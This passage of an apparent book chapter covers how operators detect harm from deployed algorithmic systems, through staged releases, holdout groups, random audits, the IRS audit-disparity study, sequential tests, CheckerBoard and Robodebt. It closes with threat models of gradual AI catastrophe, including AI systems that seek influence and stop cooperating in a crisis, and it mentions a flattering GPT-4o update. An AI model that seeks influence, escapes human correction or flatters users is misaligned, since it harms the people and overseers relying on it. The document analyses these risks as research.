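How large a stage must be depends on how rare the harm is. If a system harms each user with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one case among n users is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

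n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

For a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, that is about 30,000 people:

| People in the stage | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

This assumes that the operator hears about every case. If only one victim in ten complains, the stage needs 300,000 people.

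Recognising that the system caused the harm takes many more, unless the harm is so unusual that a single case is convincing. People have breakdowns, lose money and quarrel with their families without any help from a chatbot. The operator therefore has to compare users of the new version with a group of equal size that still has the old one. The formula from Gower-Winter and Krempl gives the numbers needed when the new version adds 1 case per 10,000 people to those that would have occurred anyway:

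| Cases per 10,000, old version | Cases per 10,000, new version | People per group, even chance of detection | People per group, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 115,000 | 235,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 806,000 | 1.6 million |
| 100 | 101 | 7.6 million | 15.6 million |

The extra harm is the same in each row, but it is much harder to detect when the problem is already common. Only the largest services have enough users for the test in the last row, and a rare harm also affects the most people on those services. If a stage of 30,000 users produces no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, which would mean 50,000 people among 500 million users.

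Knowing who is at risk also makes a smaller test possible. If all the harm falls on 1% of users, and 1 in 100 of them suffers it, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. Testing about 300 people from that group would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Staff could also read all of their conversations, with the users' consent, instead of waiting for complaints.

The pace of release matters as much as the size of the stages. Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000 and takes four weeks to appear, and the operator doubles the number of users every week, starting from 30,000. By the time the first cases appear, 480,000 people have the new version and about 48 of them have been harmed or soon will be. Each stage should last longer than the slowest harm the operator is worried about takes to appear. No company is likely to wait years, so for harms that slow it can only keep a random holdout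 group on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one.

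## Finding errors in a running system

Operators usually monitor a running system by comparing its predictions with what happens and investigating any drop in accuracy. This method can be unreliable for a system that acts on people, because the system can change the outcomes its operators use to judge it. Weather forecasts do not have this problem because they do not affect the weather.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, discuss a case like the earlier hospital example, in which follow-up care prevents the readmissions a model predicts. If 40% of flagged patients would return without extra care, and a follow-up appointment halves that risk, then arranging follow-up for 80% of them lowers the return rate to 24%. The hospital would see the same 24% if follow-up did nothing and the model had become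 much worse at identifying patients likely to return.

Some outcomes are never observed because of the system's decisions, a problem known as selective labels. A lender, for example, doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its mistaken refusals cannot lower its measured accuracy. To find such errors, an operator needs a comparison that the system's decisions have not shaped.

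### Holdout groups

A holdout group provides one such comparison. In the earlier example of the feed with a logging error, retraining raised real viewing from 10 minutes a day to 14 without any visible error in the predictions. Suppose the operator had left 1,000 randomly chosen users on the original version. They would still watch 10 minutes, which the faulty log would record as 11, compared with 15 for everyone else. The logging error adds a minute to both figures, so the difference between them is still the 4 minutes that the system added. If viewing varies between users with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the holdout group's average has a standard error of only 0.6 minutes, so a gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

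Subtracting one version's results from the other's reveals the extra viewing but hides the logging error, along with any other fault common to both versions. Like a staged release, a holdout group needs a very large number of people to reveal a rare harm. Interference can also distort the comparison, as when a driver without a navigation app gets stuck in a jam that the app caused.

If the new version is better, the people in the holdout group lose out for as long as the comparison lasts. Replacing them every few months shares the disadvantage more fairly, but it hides any harm that takes longer to develop.

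### Random audits

A holdout group shows what a system changes, but not whether it picks the right people. To learn that, the operator has to check people the system would have passed over. A random audit does this by having investigators choose cases by lottery, regardless of their scores, and find out the truth about each one.

A lender could do this by approving 500 randomly chosen applicants its model would refuse. If 20% of them default, the lender loses an average of $1,000 per loan, using the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on a good loan and $9,000 lost on a bad one. The test would cost about $500,000 and measure the default rate among refused applicants to within about 3.5 percentage points.

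A government agency's random audits place much of the burden on the people it investigates. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, examines thousands of randomly chosen returns almost line by line. The results help it improve its formulas for selecting returns to audit and estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), a watchdog within the IRS, objects that these audits make "guinea pigs" of honest taxpayers, who lose time, pay professional fees and sometimes lose their peace of mind.

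### Racial disparities in US tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used the random audits to study errors in how the IRS selects returns for ordinary audits. The data covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014, 780,627 ordinary audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. To see the difference, suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80% probability of being Black and another 1,000 have a 20% probability, and the IRS audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others. It would audit 26 people in the first group and 14 in the second.

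- **Weighting** counts each person in the first group as 80% Black and 20% non-Black, and the reverse in the second. This gives audit rates of 2.36% and 1.64%, a gap of 0.72 points, which is too small because it mixes the two races together.
- **Regression** divides the difference between the groups' audit rates (1.2 points) by the difference in probability (0.6). This gives the correct gap of 2 points, but it would give too large a gap if living in the first group's neighbourhoods also made an audit more likely for people of any race.

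With the real data, weighting estimated the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and everyone else at 0.81 percentage points, and regression estimated it at 1.34. North Carolina voter records, which include race, supported the assumption that the true gap lay between the two estimates. The IRS had therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, without knowing anyone's race.

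Most of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Using the weighting method, the researchers estimated that the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Because of selective labels, the ordinary audits can't show whether Black claimants owed more unpaid tax, but the random audits can. After combining the two kinds of audit, the researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants at every level of underreported tax.

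To find out why, they treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population whose true tax was known, and simulated different ways of choosing the 1.45% to audit:

| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
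| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

The last row closely resembles the real audit rates, and public documents describe the main selection program as looking for people who wrongly claim credits. The choice of target therefore explains much of the disparity, as the choice of cost did in the health algorithm. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim. The largest sums came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

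Prediction errors probably widened the gap. It is 1.08 points when ranking by true overclaimed credits and 1.75 points when ranking by predicted ones. One possible cause is that the birth records used to check claims more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

An audit of a return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other returns that claimed the credit. Selecting returns by predicted underreporting instead of predicted credits would raise the share of audits involving substantial business income from 3% to 93%, which would raise the average cost of an audit from roughly $34 to $345. But each audit would also uncover about $4,200 more in underreported tax.

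The IRS's measure of success could not have revealed the problem. This measure, the "no-change rate", is the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue. According to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, it counted an audit as a success if the taxpayer did not reply. Suppose that out of 100 audits, 30 find an error, 30 find nothing and 40 get no reply. The no-change rate is only 30%, although half of the people who replied had done nothing wrong. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were more likely not to reply. Since the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could select the kinds of people who tend not to reply. Some of the risk scores in its selection program had not changed since 2001.

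In September 2023, the IRS commissioner acknowledged in a letter that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings (IRS, 2023). TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, describes what followed. The main division responsible cut the audits it opened on the credit from 183,607 to 86,521 in a year, introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilot studies of further models. One pilot tests the suggestion that the IRS should look at business expenses. But the agency had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. It has since agreed to check the demographics of its audits every year.

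Reducing the number of audits does not necessarily make them fairer. If the IRS had simply halved both audit rates, the gap between Black and other claimants would have fallen from 1.96 to 0.98 percentage points, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely as others to be audited. Staff cuts make the trend harder to interpret. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits of all kinds in 2025 than the year before.

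### Testing calibration within groups

A subgroup calibration test is much cheaper than a random audit, because it uses outcomes the operator already has. It compares the number of outcomes the model predicted for a group with the number that occurred. If person i has a predicted probability pᵢ and the group has O outcomes, the test statistic is

z = (O − Σpᵢ) / √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default, and exactly 1,000 default. The average prediction is exactly right, but in one group of 400 borrowers, 60 default instead of the expected 40. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6, so the group's defaults are 3.3 standard deviations above the expected number. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

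An operator who tests many groups will see some large values by luck. With 20 independent groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% by 20 corrects for this but raises the threshold for z from about 2 to 3, so the operator needs more data to detect a problem in a small group.

The test can only find errors in what the model predicts, for people whose outcomes the operator sees, in groups that someone thought to check. The health algorithm that predicted costs, for example, would have passed it.

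Feng and colleagues describe a version for cases where the prediction influences treatment. The hospital's model makes two predictions for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment and one without, and the hospital checks the one that matches the care the patient received. This works only if doctors' choices depend only on recorded facts. If doctors also arrange follow-up for patients who look frail, and nobody records frailty, the comparison is biased and the hospital cannot detect the bias from its data.

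### Repeated looks at the data

Operators want to discover faults quickly, so they test the data repeatedly as it accumulates. If they apply an ordinary 5% test to all the data so far after each equal batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 25% after twenty, and it keeps rising. Sequential tests set the threshold so that the total risk of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often the operator tests. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses one such test, MaxSPRT, to monitor medical products after their release.

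Another common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose a hospital wants at least 40% of its model's warnings to be right. In its simplest form, the statistic after warning t is

C(t) = max[0, C(t − 1) + 0.4 − r(t)],

where r(t) is 1 if the warning was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each wrong warning adds 0.4 and each right one subtracts 0.6. If 40% are right, the additions and subtractions balance on average. If only 30% are right, the sum rises by 0.1 per warning, or by about 20 over 200 warnings. The alarm sounds when C(t) crosses a control limit, which the hospital sets to keep the risk of a false alarm over the whole period at, say, 10%. Because the sum never falls below zero, years of good performance cannot conceal a recent decline.

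This simple version fails when warnings lead to treatment that prevents the outcome. Feng and colleagues correct for this by randomising follow-up, so that each flagged patient has a known probability p of going without it. A correct warning about a patient without follow-up counts as 1/p, and all other warnings count as zero. The average of these values equals the share of warnings that would have been right if nobody had received follow-up. With ordinary hospital data, the researchers estimate p from doctors' past choices. This is harder the more closely doctors follow the model, because fewer flagged patients go without follow-up.

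The methods were compared in simulations where patients' risks suddenly rose after the 500th patient. The uncorrected CUSUM was sometimes the fastest to raise the alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Checking whether predictions were overconfident, either overall or in particular groups, was consistently the most powerful of the corrected methods. Randomising treatment helped only if the change affected patients who received the less common treatment.

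*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that controls false alarms even if the model and doctors' use of it keep changing. But a hospital that monitors only untreated patients can miss a serious decline in the model's performance if doctors treat nearly all the patients it affects.

Sequential tests limit false alarms caused by chance, but they don't correct for bias. If one group's records are slightly wrong, the difference will look more certain as data accumulate, until the bias alone triggers an alarm. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* therefore combines MaxSPRT with a correction for bias. Researchers estimate the bias by applying the same analysis to outcomes they know the product does not affect.

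### The CheckerBoard method

When an alarm shows that the data has changed, which statisticians call "drift", the operator still has to find out why. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish drift that comes from outside, such as an ageing population, from drift that a model causes, as when a hospital's system for prioritising patients alters who turns up. Retraining may be enough to deal with outside drift, but if the model caused the drift, retraining may reinforce the feedback loop between the model and its data.

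In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose an experiment called CheckerBoard to distinguish changes caused by a system's predictions from changes with other causes. Suppose a lender suspects that approving certain applicants attracts more like them. It could approve applicants in some income bands and refuse those in others, then swap the bands after every 1,000 applications. If its decisions influence who applies, applicants should become more common in whichever bands it is approving. A recession would also change who applies, but that change would not reverse with every swap.

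The algorithm has three stages:

1. **Assign predictions by pattern.** For the t-th person, with feature value x, predict 1 if ⌊x/f⌋ + ⌊t/τ⌋ is even and 0 if it is odd. Here f is the width of the bands, τ is the number of people between swaps, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
2. **Measure the change in each period.** Take the first w and last w people between two swaps. For each class, calculate how much more common people with correct predictions became (a), and do the same for people with wrong predictions (b).
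3. **Compare the two lists.** After many periods, apply the Mann–Whitney test, which uses the statistic U, the number of pairs (a, b) in which a is larger, with ties counting as half.

With 100,000 people and a swap after every 1,000, there are 100 values of each kind and 10,000 pairs. If predictions have no influence, U should be near 5,000. A value far from 5,000 suggests that the model is causing drift.

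In simulations, the method usually detected strong effects and missed very weak ones. In one set of tests, correct predictions made similar cases rarer. The method detected this effect in 4% of runs at its weakest, 50% when it was 10 times stronger, and 100% when it was 100 times stronger. The method still worked well when there were sudden outside changes, unless they came more often than the swaps. In some settings, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set the test's threshold at 1%.

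The method also has to run before the model reaches a stable point, because after that the model no longer changes the data and there is no drift to detect. The detection rate dropped noticeably once a model that caused drift of its own handled a quarter of the cases. A conventional drift detector that looks for rising error failed in every setting, because the feedback loops did not raise the error and could even lower it.

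The researchers have tested CheckerBoard only on artificial feedback loops, which they added to three real datasets. The method worked well on two but failed on the third, where one class made up only 0.17% of cases. CheckerBoard also requires an operator to knowingly make many wrong decisions, which may be tolerable for video recommendations but not for medical treatment.

### Pooling individual reports

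People harmed by a system may notice an error before its operator does, but one person can rarely tell whether the error is isolated or part of a pattern. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a sequential test that uses reports from the people affected. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system.

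Let m be the group's share of users, and suppose the operator wants to know whether its share of reports is more than β times as large. For each report, x is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The evidence W starts at zero, and each report changes it to

new W = W + ln[1 + λ(x − βm)],

where λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much each report counts, and the algorithm adjusts it using earlier reports. The operator flags the group when W reaches ln(k/α), where k is the number of groups tested and α is the acceptable risk of any false alarm.

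Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and λ stays at 1. A report from the group adds ln(1.8), or 0.59, to W, and any other report subtracts 0.22. With 29 groups and a 10% risk of a false alarm, the threshold is ln(290), or 5.67. If half of all reports come from the group, W rises by 0.18 per report on average and reaches the threshold after about 31 reports. If 20% come from the group, W tends to fall.

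The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the group is overrepresented. If the group is not overrepresented, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290. The operator can check the result after every report without raising that limit.

Dai and colleagues applied the test to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. With β = 2, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed the higher risk for young men. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, but doctors had published case reports of it in early 2021.

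A group can be overrepresented among reports without suffering more harm, because some groups may report more readily. If a group has β times its expected share of reports, and files at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the average, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, if β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group has at least 1.4 times the average risk.

The researchers also simulated reports from people refused mortgages by three large American lenders, to find groups whose members were often refused despite healthy finances. When everyone who was refused filed a report and β was 1.4, the test flagged its first group after an average of 1,073 reports, and that group's true risk was 1.72 times the average. With β = 1.8, the test needed nearly 10,000 reports. A quicker but less rigorous test sometimes flagged groups with little extra risk. In one setting where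 people with poor finances were the most likely to report, the first group it flagged had an average risk only 5% above normal.

Pooling reports cannot reveal harm that falls equally on every group, or harm that people do not recognise, such as missing out on extra care because of a score they never saw.

### Robodebt and the warnings that changed nothing

Detecting an error helps little if the operator does not act on it. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits, compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with annual figures from the tax office. If the two disagreed and the person did not supply payslips or similar evidence, the system assumed the person had earned the annual income evenly over the year.

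Benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Suppose someone claimed benefits while out of work for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13. The system averaged the A$26,000 total to A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit was A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (invented figures), the person was entitled to A$500 in each fortnight without work and owed nothing. The system would calculate an entitlement of only A$50 and issue a debt for the A$450 difference in each of those 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850.

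Averaging does no harm if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people who claim benefits move in and out of work, and for them the error tended to create debts. Automation spread this systematic error quickly. By late 2016, the scheme was starting about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

The scheme was a fixed rule and learned nothing from data, so it needed no feedback loop to do damage. It also needed no sophisticated test to expose it, because warnings came from the start:

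| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law | The government began a pilot in 2015 and automated the scheme in 2016 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Complaints poured in from people with false debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| March 2017 | Tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt | The government did not appeal, and kept averaging for other people |
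| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness and poor communication | The agency improved its letters and website |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz gave draft advice that averaging was unlawful | The department never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | In November, the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone |

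On 27 November 2019, the Federal Court declared a debt against Deanna Amato invalid, with the government's consent. In May 2020, the government promised to refund 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. A Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

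The tribunal's rulings had little effect beyond the individual cases. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government could correct one debt without checking how many others had the same flaw. The Ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the agency held. This assessed only whether the system followed its rule, not whether the rule was sound.

Staff could have tested the rule with a random audit, choosing 100 debts by lottery and getting the payslips from employers. If one debt in five was wrong, a sample of just 30 would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one wrong debt. Instead, the scheme counted people's failure to reply as evidence against them, as the IRS's no-change rate does.

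### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes monitoring a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in lending, recruitment, public benefits and policing. Its main requirements are:

- **Feedback loops.** If a system keeps learning after its release, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. They must also take measures against any loop that remains.
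- **Monitoring after release.** Under Article 72, the provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant.
- **Duties of users.** Under Article 26, organisations that use a system must monitor it and tell the provider about risks. They must suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.
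- **Serious incidents.** Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 days if someone has died.
- **Individual complaints.** Article 85 lets anyone complain to the authorities about a suspected breach of the Act, and Article 87 protects people who report one.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The right to complain has applied since 2 August 2026, but until the high-risk duties start, it covers only breaches of the rules already in force. Systems on the market before the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended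 for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Act does not require a holdout group, a random audit or any particular statistical test. A provider that tracks only accuracy could collect a lot of data and still miss a self-fulfilling prediction. The duty to report incidents depends on someone linking a particular harm to the system, which is hard when the harm is slightly worse odds for thousands of people. Dai and colleagues present their test as one way to make individual complaints useful on a larger scale, but the Act does not require authorities to pool complaints this way.

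The Act might not have covered Robodebt. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule.

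## Could these errors accumulate into a catastrophe?

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people, but legal challenges eventually ended the scheme. Some researchers argue that many AI systems acting together could do damage that nobody could undo. The catastrophe they have in mind is human extinction, or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The argument has four premises:

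1. AI systems take over more and more decisions about people.
2. Their measures of people's interests are wrong, and many systems share the same errors.
3. The damage is slow or hard to see.
4. The means of correcting it, such as courts, elections, complaints and competition, grow weaker.

Some systems have already met the first three, including the American health algorithms that used cost as a proxy for illness. The resulting harm is widespread, but it becomes a permanent catastrophe only if people grow less able to find and reverse it.

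To see why, suppose AI systems add h units of damage a year, and institutions repair a share c of the existing damage D each year. Damage then changes by h − cD a year and settles at h/c. If c is always 50%, damage settles at twice the yearly addition.

Now suppose that damage also wears down the institutions that repair it, so that c = 0.5 − 0.01D. Damage can settle only where h = (0.5 − 0.01D)D, and the right side is never more than 6.25:

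| New damage a year | Final level, constant repair | Final level, weakening repair | Sudden extra damage needed for runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10 | more than 30 |
| 6 | 12 | 20 | more than 10 |
| 7 | 14 | grows without limit | none |

Raising new damage from 6 to 7 makes things slightly worse if repair stays constant, but leads to collapse if repair weakens as damage grows. The numbers are arbitrary, and the main dispute is whether repair weakens in this way.

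### Three accounts of a slow catastrophe

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. It can't use this method to learn how to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement would show whether it had succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favours persuasion.

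Christiano expects proxies to become worse measures of what people care about as systems get better at pursuing those proxies. A police force that aims for fewer complaints may at first prevent crime, but eventually it hides its failures and discourages people from complaining. He expects people to notice such problems and choose better measures for a while, but as the systems grow more complex, choosing those measures will also come to rely on trial and error, and therefore on goals that are easy to measure.

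This account is roughly Goodhart's law applied to a whole society. There may be no moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer for a while. A country that slows down also falls behind economically and militarily. The essay describes a more sudden collapse too, in which AI systems that seek influence for themselves stop cooperating during a war or other crisis. Evidence about errors in behavioural models has little bearing on that danger, because it comes from the systems' own goals.

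*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) emphasises how much institutions depend on people. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without their work, taxes and military service. Governments have therefore had reasons to educate their citizens and to avoid provoking them too far. If AI does most of the work, generates most of the tax revenue and runs the security forces, those reasons become much weaker. The paper compares such governments to states that live off oil revenue and can pay less attention to their citizens.

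Using one institution to correct another may not help. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on the government for that income, and the government depends less on them.

This process could happen even if every behavioural model were accurate. A company might know exactly what people want but have no reason to provide it once those people have nothing to offer in return. Errors in the models are not the main cause, but they could speed the process up, for example if officials relied on satisfaction scores that stayed high while people lost influence.

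*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how smaller harms could build up and weaken society until some event triggers its collapse. In a thought experiment set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have already eroded trust and stability. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

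Christiano and Kulveit et al. each describe something that resembles the last row of the invented model, where the capacity for repair weakens until it can't keep up with ordinary damage. Kasirzadeh describes a society closer to the middle row, which seems stable but can no longer absorb a large shock.

The three accounts also differ on why the damage would be permanent. In Christiano's account, human reasoning can no longer compete with the systems it would have to correct. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing the bargaining power they would need to regain control. In Kasirzadeh's account, failures spread through closely connected systems and overwhelm every attempt at recovery.

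The last of these seems to me the hardest to establish, because past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to Covid-19. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but not that the world would fail to recover.

### Resistance, competition and delay

Critics reply that people resist harm by leaving services, complaining, voting and suing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

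The objection is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but argue that AI will make them less effective. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with software. Kasirzadeh also allows for temporary recoveries and refers to a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. The disagreement is therefore about how long resistance will keep working.

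The historical evidence is inconclusive. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, but accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Resistance could also cause harm. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from conflict over AI that people expect to arrive. That possibility makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but it doesn't make the future safe.

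Differences between countries and companies offer another protection. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a mistake in one place need not occur everywhere. Competing systems help in the same way if their errors differ, though several language models have made the same errors. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to disadvantage any country that holds back. If they are right, the differences between countries will shrink over time.

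Other critics think institutions will have time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations, laws and working habits have to change before a new technology can have its full effect. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

This is more reassuring about hospitals than about systems that one organisation can switch on for everyone. The flattering GPT-4o update reached all users in two days, and Robodebt grew from a pilot to a mass scheme in less than two years. Slow adoption also helps little if nobody notices the harm, and all three accounts of catastrophe assume gradual change.

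In the discussion below Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman raised a different objection. He argued that if people have AI that is fairly well aligned with their wishes, they will use it to build better systems and to reverse harms such as manipulation by feeds that maximise clicks. If they can no longer do this, they will soon lose control almost completely. Shulman therefore expects one of these outcomes rather than a long, gradual decline. Christiano had already said in the same exchange that the period he described might be brief, and that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.

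Shulman's reasoning works best for errors that everyone wants to fix. A platform's operator may know how to make its feed less manipulative and still prefer the extra clicks. Whether the operator corrects the error then depends largely on how much it would lose by doing so, which experiments can measure.

### Experiments with feeds and political attitudes

Field experiments on social media test part of the argument, which is whether a system that acts on millions of people changes what they think. Here are four of them:

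| Platform | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order | Three months | None detected |
| X, published 2025 | Less polarising content | Ten days | Gap in feelings towards the parties fell by 2.1 points |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | More conservative views when switched on, no effect when switched off |
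| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Up to six months | Gap in feelings towards the parties fell by 1.5 points |

The 2020 experiments took place during the US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that chronological feeds substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. These feeds also showed people more political and untrustworthy content, although Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Despite these changes, the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a related experiment in which Facebook users saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, which also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

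These results are evidence against the idea that a feed's ranking keeps people polarised from week to week, but they provide less evidence of what the ranking has already done to them. In Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment on X, 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed, so for most people the experiment could measure only the effect of leaving it. Among the roughly 1,200 who started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important.

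People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, which could explain part of the contrast. Party loyalty hardly changed, but the University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such deep identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether feeds could reduce hostility. They used a browser extension to show 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five re-ranked versions. One version promoted thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

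Before and after the change, participants rated their own party and the other party from 0 to 100. Across all five alternatives, the gap between the two ratings fell by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. They found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

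The new rankings changed active use only slightly. It fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. This is modest evidence against the claim that operators always lose out to competitors when they correct a harmful system. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and a company might object to even a small drop in use across all its users.

### What short experiments can miss

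A change too slow for a trial to detect can still become large over years. Suppose a feed moved everyone's opinions by 0.005 standard deviations a month. The total shift would be 0.6 standard deviations after ten years, five times what Gauthier and colleagues found, but only 0.008 after seven weeks. A seven-week experiment would need about 240,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

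That calculation shows what a trial could miss, but it is not evidence that opinions drift this way. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking over about three months. If so, their experiment was long enough to capture most of the direct effect on each person, and multiplying that effect over ten years would be a mistake.

Running the same trial for longer would not remove interference. If politicians write angrier posts because a feed rewards them, people in both groups read those posts. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure such changes. They expect that their rankings would do more good if a whole platform adopted them, because creators would have a reason to post more constructive content, but they have not tested this.

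Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that collective effects explain how accurate predictions about individuals can make society more polarised and less healthy. Lerman does not test this theory, and notes that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health.

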